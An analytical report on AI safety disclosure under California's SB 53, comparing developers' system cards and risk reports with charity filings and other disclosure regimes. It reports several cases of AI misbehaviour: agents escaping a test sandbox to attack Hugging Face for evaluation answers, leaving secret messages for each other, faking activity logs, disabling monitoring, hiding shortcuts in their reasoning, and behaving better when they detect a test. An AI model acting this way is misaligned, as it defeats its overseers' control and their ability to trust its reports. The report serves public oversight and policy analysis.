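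In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model escaping human oversight). It would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine which precautions OpenAI had to take. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentions a tier.

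OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its approach was still based on an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI's system cards do assess models under the older policy. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also groups its capability assessments by that policy's categories.

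That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the older policy covers, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the policy does not assess. That danger was no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment and reached the internet.

The cards do contain evidence about loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it can evade monitoring, as well as outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. But it gives no tier for loss of control, so readers cannot tell which of the promised precautions apply.

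The legal question may depend on whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them, which it may have done privately. But OpenAI must also publish a summary of its assessment results, and that summary seems incomplete without the result that determines the precautions.

### How a developer can get the result it wants

A complete report can still mislead, because the developer designs the tests. A charity has similar freedom when it divides the cost of a mailing between fundraising and programs, but accounting standards at least cover that decision.

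One choice developers make is how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks at each attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 20. With ten independent attempts per task, it will solve about 89, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model solves 50, the number of attempts determines whether the model needs them.

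Both scores would be accurate, but allowing ten attempts is probably more realistic, since a real attacker can try again. Better tools or extra training would also change the score, so a reader who sees only the score knows little about what the model could do for a determined attacker. Missing detail about methods is therefore a more serious gap than a missing figure for water use.

Developers also choose which tests to run, and they run out of useful ones. A test is saturated when a model scores so close to full marks that further improvement can barely raise the score. Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. A company in this position has to rely more on judgment or on asking its staff.

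Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not support it adequately. The report's staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

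The developer also decides what result counts as dangerous, and can change that threshold as a model approaches it. xAI's framework once required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Zhu, xAI replaced this in June 2026 with a general requirement that risks be acceptable. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in June and again in July, according to the changelog of a framework it publishes for legal compliance. Anthropic has removed the framework's earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

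A company that revises its thresholds may still apply them honestly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, although a sceptic would have expected the company to move the threshold instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said this meant it needed stronger safeguards.

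Models can also make test results unreliable. If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than in ordinary use, and the developer can then honestly report a good result. Charity accounts don't have this problem, because an invoice does not change when an auditor looks at it. OpenAI addresses the problem in a section of Astra's system card on "metagaming", which means that a model reasons about how it is being tested or graded.

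Developers look for such reasoning in the text a model writes while it works through a problem. That check depends on the model writing down what drives its behaviour. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the same system card reports a substantial decline in OpenAI's ability to monitor the model through this text. OpenAI's most capable public model at the time was therefore also harder to check, and readers know this because OpenAI published the finding.

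### Bad news that companies published

Developers have disclosed quite a lot that makes them look bad. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. The model partly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Those it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

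This disclosure is valuable because other developers can learn from it to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and no outsider could have discovered the mistake from the finished model. Google had little to gain by admitting it, except perhaps a reputation for candour.

Anthropic's 186-page August report contains similar admissions. The company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automated filter meant to stop people from using its models for chemical or biological weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical about these reports but changed his mind. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He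 would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would report them all. His view assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

OpenAI said in September that it would not release a newer version of Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Without the announcement, the public would have had no reason to know that the model existed.

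Some of these admissions, such as the announcement about Astra, may help sales, because a company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking also tells customers that the model is powerful. Admitting to an eleven-month gap in a safety filter doesn't attract customers, so disclosures of that kind are better evidence that a company is trying to be honest, though readers still can't tell what it chose to leave out.

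### A public report and its private version

METR was able to check for one such omission because Anthropic let it read a private version of the August report. The public and private versions both discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup affects safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to find problems in each one, and outsiders have less time to react.

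Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

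The public sentence was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. News coverage such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the simpler version, that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

The omitted doubt affected the report's conclusions. Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report had much less reason to suspect this.

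In November, METR also published its own estimate. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them. On one combined measure of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, a subjective judgment.

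Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR also said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

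The reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing the evidence might increase the danger being assessed if it shows how to speed up AI research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' assessment and thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

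Anthropic is not necessarily less honest than its competitors. SB 53 did not require it to give METR access, and if a company shows its private reports to nobody, outsiders can't tell whether it has softened them. In March, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly in a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage.

### Who controls what the evaluator can say

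METR's evidence and Anthropic's control over what METR published varied between pieces of work. In September, METR (2026) contributed a summary to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. The November assessment of acceleration was the most in-depth.

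| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic, plus a few of METR's own tests over ten working days | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto it or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
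| Acceleration assessment, November | Unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal training metrics and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say where this mattered |

A reader who learns from a system card that an independent organisation evaluated the model might imagine something more like the last row than the first. METR is open about the difference and begins its summaries with a note on independence. It worked unpaid on the Mythos evaluations, so it had no fee to lose by being critical, but it could lose access. Unlike the insurers that guarantee nonprofits' bonds, METR could only ask for information. Even in the November assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not get to try the unreleased models itself.

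The terms may improve. Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and they expect future terms to differ. However, the same editing right still applied to METR's summary for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) completed the observations in September but published the summary in November, and it refers readers to the acceleration assessment for a view based on much more internal information.

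Evaluators also depend on the employees who talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

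Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what rules they had agreed to. A company that gives an evaluator confidential information needs some rules about who may pass it on, and an employee could break them for good reasons. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, because someone who doesn't know exactly what got a colleague fired will probably tell an evaluator less.

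SB 53's whistleblower protections may not help employees much. The law does not protect employees who report to a private evaluator such as METR, even though the evaluator may be the only outsider with enough technical knowledge to understand what they have seen.

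## Who has acted on what AI safety reports say?

A developer usually learns of a dangerous test result before anyone else and can act on it without waiting for a reader. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, because the model was reaching the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said that tighter security in testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

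A company that accepts such costs is taking its results seriously, but it would have had the same reason to pause if it had kept them secret. To learn what publication adds, researchers have to look at what companies do after an outsider publishes a finding.

### What companies do with outside findings

The best evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected evaluations that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed the findings in stages.

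| | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. They classified a finding as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks. A company therefore can't easily dismiss these findings as outsiders' worries about trivial matters.

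They found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 86%. The test was strict, requiring the company to document a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and to say explicitly that it was responding to the finding.

Suppose an evaluator shows that a model will help a user grow a dangerous virus if the user claims to be a vaccine researcher, and the company then adds a filter. The filter counts as a response only if the company credits the evaluator, not if it adds the filter without telling anyone or announces it without saying what prompted it.

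The share of serious findings that companies ignored could therefore be well below 86%. If they had privately fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have ignored 77 of the 179, or 43%. Some evaluations came out only a few months before the study, which left companies little time to respond.

A company can make a model safer by fixing problems privately, but outsiders then cannot tell which problems they still need to press it to fix. An evaluator can repeat the test on a public model, but a better result may mean only that the company has blocked that particular prompt.

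Governments rarely acted on the findings either. Casper and colleagues documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and binding action in only one case. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, transport and finance, they concluded that formal procedures for access, response and follow-up might lead companies to respond more consistently. Unlike an aviation regulator, which can ground an aircraft, a private AI evaluator can usually only publish its results.

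### Customers

No published study appears to have tested, even crudely, whether customers choose or abandon an AI model because of its safety report. Claims that system cards discipline developers through the market are therefore guesses. For charities, economists can compare decades of filings with the donations each charity received.

The effect of a system card on sales would be hard to measure, because developers usually publish the card on the day they release the model, and early sales also reflect the model's price and abilities. A better test would need bad news about a company at a time when its products had not changed. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had attacked another company, but it released the full version of GPT-5.6 in the same month.

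There is also reason to expect a weak response from customers, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its customers. After the July attack, OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A customer who believed this might still have left on principle, but had little self-interested reason to leave. Businesses that run AI agents on their own systems have more to lose and may read the reports more carefully.

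Some intermediaries do try to make the information easier to use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, assesses the risks of nine leading AI companies twice a year, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In its index, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. No research comparable to that on Charity Navigator's stars shows whether companies lose business because of a bad assessment.

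### Investors

Research on how investors react to safety reports is missing too. Anthropic and OpenAI published most of their reports while they were private companies, so researchers had no daily share price to check for a reaction.

Investors have one advantage over other readers. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public normally has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a materially false statement or misleading omission in that document, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. SB 53 doesn't give readers of safety reports a similar right to sue.

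On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

Anthropic said it based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so it could say it had met the threshold without accepting METR's view of its current models. The timing does not show whether METR's assessment, the risk of lawsuits or something else prompted the statement.

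Investors may also welcome facts that worry safety researchers. Anthropic reported in an October filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Investors could see that as a sign of productivity, even if it alarms people who fear that AI research is moving faster than safety checks. Legal liability gives Anthropic a reason to get the figure right, but doesn't make shareholders want slower research. Securities law also focuses on what matters to an investor's decision, so a company could leave out a danger to the public if it would cost the company little.

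### An attack below the reporting threshold

The main test of enforcement so far began with an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. In July 2026 the models escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

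The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports. Jonathan Snow of the office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported. Most types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any such harm in this case.

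The exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring is harder to rule out. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, although KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of the attack in late August. They found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was reportable deception, but would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before the investigation came out.

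The investigators could not answer some of the questions that matter most for oversight. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how effectively it investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would need to know both to decide whether the company had been negligent.

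Journalists found at least one incident that OpenAI had not announced. Reuters linked the company to agents that hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 also did not cover that incident or the unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after the Hugging Face attack.

### Calls for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development and to make companies monitor models for serious incidents while still in training or testing.

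It proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, but an attack on the developer's own systems might not. California alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

The changes could help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller developers more, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI had similarly warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

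Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but thought more work remained. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits. An auditor might have noticed weak monitoring before July, but could have missed a fault in one test environment. In September, Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down.

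The August hearing shows that legislators use published information, since they questioned officials about an attack that no company had been required to report. But they knew little about how well the law was working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records of the incident and got little.

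According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York amended its act to follow California's within three months of SB 53 taking effect, so its legislators had little evidence from the new reports to draw on.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general acted within weeks of the announcement. In early August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they relied on "facts already in the public record" to say that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on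 30 September and sued on 16 November.

The two laws California cites are much broader than SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights the community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

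Much of the case rests on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, the company assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The attorney general also uses OpenAI's less flattering publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, that found more capable models harder to supervise.

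OpenAI appears to have told the state more than it told the public. The complaint says the company "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about at most about a third of them. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others, if any, were trivial.

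It is unclear whether the subpoena produced the higher figure. The complaint's introduction presents the figure as an admission to the office. It also harshly criticizes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas, which it describes as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even a state, with far more leverage than a private evaluator, evidently did not settle the matter quickly by using its power to demand records.

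OpenAI rejects the accusation of secrecy. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. It also says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

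In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had disclosed models escaping containment, and it noted that the others' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures. If states sue the companies that publish the most, other companies have a reason to publish less. But Hugging Face had already revealed the breach, so OpenAI could not have avoided all scrutiny by staying silent. The deception claim is also mainly about OpenAI's assurances, which gives companies a reason to be more careful about saying their systems are secure.

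Public statements are convenient evidence because a state does not have to obtain them from the company. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to consumers, claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements but makes the other allegations only "upon information and belief". A system card could be used as evidence in the same way if investigators later found that the company's internal records contradicted it.

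California is asking for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. The state would have to prove 200 violations against each defendant to reach $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The other remedies could matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

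### Federal inquiries and penalties under SB 53

The FTC is also using a general law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency began the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

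Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC has long had power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it can compare a company's public claims with its internal records without a new AI law. The FTC has not announced any findings, and whether a safety report prompted the inquiry is not known.

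No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The attorney general's office then told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The group later made an allegation about missing risk tiers, which Forlini reported in September, but no public SB 53 case seems to have followed.

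Officials may have acted on confidential reports without announcing it. Legislators and the governor can receive companies' incident reports, although CalMatters (2025) notes that alleged trade secrets may be removed first. The public has to wait for the first anonymised summary in 2027.

There may also have been no penalties because companies are complying with the law, which requires so little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. In the Hugging Face suit, however, the state can argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or dangerous even if the company's safety plan permitted it.

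## Do the findings about charities carry over to AI, and what would make the reports more useful?

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, while most research on charities draws on years or decades of filings, so it is too early for firm conclusions about AI safety reports. But the charity research supports some definite predictions, and evidence already exists on a few of them.

| Prediction | Evidence from charities | AI so far |
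|---|---|---|
| Organisations will use their discretion in their own favour | Virtually all errors in the case studies made overhead look lower | Mostly borne out |
| Few lay readers will look | Only 35% of donors had researched any gift | Untested |
| The figure that is easiest to judge will get the most attention | Donors who can't judge impact judge overhead | Untested, because there is no standard figure |
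| Organisations will cluster just on the right side of a threshold | Ratings bunch just above the four-star line | Untested, with conflicting cases |
| Unchecked figures will be worse | Nonprofits that had to have an audit recorded telemarketing income more accurately | Borne out for documentation, untested for accuracy |
| Specific questions will produce usable evidence | Charities reported more than 1,000 thefts and other diversions | Contradicted by the first big case |

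Developers have mostly used their discretion as charities did. Of the material changes Zhu found in existing safety commitments, three-quarters weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The exceptions are cases where Google and Anthropic chose to publish failures that outsiders could not have found.

The few known threshold decisions by AI developers differ. Anthropic's public report put its research speedup just below a factor of two, while OpenAI announced that its Astra model had crossed a critical threshold. Mayo needed thousands of charity ratings to detect bunching, and AI developers have not published enough threshold decisions for a similar test.

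The best evidence on unchecked figures comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. It checked whether each result came with the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none.

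In the same data, only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, so readers can rarely compare an AI result with a second record. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these differences, so they are not evidence of cheating. But a reader with only the developer's figure cannot tell whether an outsider would have got a different one.

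The prediction about specific questions failed because California set a much higher threshold for reporting than Form 990 does. SB 53 also requires reports of specific incidents, but state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. OpenAI might have reported the attack if the threshold had been lower. Another difference is that a charity reporting a theft is usually the victim, whereas OpenAI would have been reporting its own failure.

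### Restaurants and heart surgeons

The record of charities would be a poor guide to AI if charities were an unusual case. Economists have closely studied two other disclosure regimes. In both, the organisations responded to the published measure, but it is much less clear whether the public was better off.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are the standard example of disclosure that works. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after the county introduced the grades and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. They also estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, based on a comparison of admissions in Los Angeles and the rest of California between 1995 and 1999.

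The estimate for illness has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 125, their return to 100 is a 20% fall, even if the grades do nothing. The researchers also found the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading.

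The reanalysis was about illness, so customers may still have responded to the grades and restaurants may still have become cleaner. But the restaurants had advantages that AI reports lack, including a simple grade in the window and a government inspector to measure hygiene. If it is hard to show that disclosure protected people even with these advantages, a shorter and clearer system card will probably not be enough to protect the public from dangerous models.

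Report cards for heart surgery may have done harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations. In New York, the death rate adjusted for patients' health fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992 (Hannan and colleagues, 1994, *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*). The fall may reflect better care, but surgeons can also improve their figures by choosing healthier patients.

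New York tried to prevent this by adjusting for risk:

adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

Suppose a surgeon has performed 100 operations, with three expected deaths and three actual ones, in a state where the average death rate is 3%. The surgeon's adjusted rate is also 3%. The next patient has a 30% risk of dying, but the state's formula puts the risk at 10% because it leaves out some of what the surgeon can see. If the surgeon operates, the adjusted rate will rise on average to about 3.2% (3.3 / 3.1 × 3%). The surgeon therefore has a reason to leave the operation to someone else, even though it may be the patient's best chance.

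Surgeons said they were responding to this incentive. In a Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with patients elsewhere. They followed heart attack patients whether or not they later had surgery, so that surgeons' choice of patients would not skew the results. Report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led hospitals and surgeons to avoid sicker patients. On balance, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. The researchers limited this conclusion to the short run.

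For an AI developer, avoiding a test that might go badly is the equivalent of turning away a sick patient. If a public index ranked companies by how often their models escaped control, a company could improve its rank by monitoring its models less. A duty to report incidents therefore needs a separate check on how hard the company looks for them.

### How AI developers differ from charities

There are only a dozen or so frontier AI developers, far fewer than there are charities. This makes enforcement easier but research harder, because most of what is known about charities comes from samples of thousands. It also makes auditors more dependent on each client. If four audit firms shared twelve developers equally, and each developer paid the same fee, every client would provide a third of its auditor's income from this work.

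AI reports also have more expert readers than charity returns do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes conversations with researchers at AI companies who study rival companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies handle problems such as monitoring. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn from each other mainly through publication. This benefit does not depend on pressure from customers or regulators. But Cotra says the reports are rarely detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be.

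No single number dominates AI reports as the program ratio dominates charity returns. This makes it harder for developers to win approval by improving one figure, but also harder for readers to compare developers. A new headline score would recreate the problem charities had. Gasser et al. (2026) point out in *AI's Measurement Trap* that people judged by a metric tend to pursue it instead of the goal behind it. They add that AI makes this harder to avoid because models can sometimes recognise a test and work out its purpose.

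A dangerous model may harm people who are not its customers, which weakens market pressure. Charity donors do not receive the charity's services either, but most give because they care about the people it serves, while a business usually buys an AI model for its own work. Public pressure on AI companies may therefore have to come through voters. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed down.

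Annual reporting, which charities use, suits AI less well because AI systems can change quickly. A Form 990 describes a year that has ended, but an AI company can make a system more dangerous the day after an evaluation by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter, without changing the model itself. Illinois will require only one audit a year. Daniel Ho, who led the reanalysis of the restaurant grades, has since argued for ongoing evaluation of AI over one-off tests (Ho, Martin and Tagal 2026).

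Secrecy is also easier to justify for AI companies than for charities, because publishing how a tester defeated a model's safeguards could help someone else do the same. This is a reason to give some evidence only to a regulator or an auditor, who can also judge whether a company is using the danger as an excuse to withhold it from the public.

### Producing evidence that someone can check

Legislators and companies have put much of their effort into verification, in which an outsider confirms what a developer says. Cotra thinks this is premature, because companies' claims about whether they could lose control of their models are too general to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. When a company reports good scores on tests of a model's behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

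Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that an investigator was not lying, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence. They could also tell a thorough investigator from a lenient one, which is difficult when investigators publish only a verdict.

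Charity reports are easier to check than AI safety reports. Auditors and reporters could check a telemarketer's fee because it was a sum of money and left a record, although dividing a joint cost took judgment. There is no such record for the claim that a model poses a low risk of escaping human control, so an auditor who confirms it may only be agreeing with the company's opinion.

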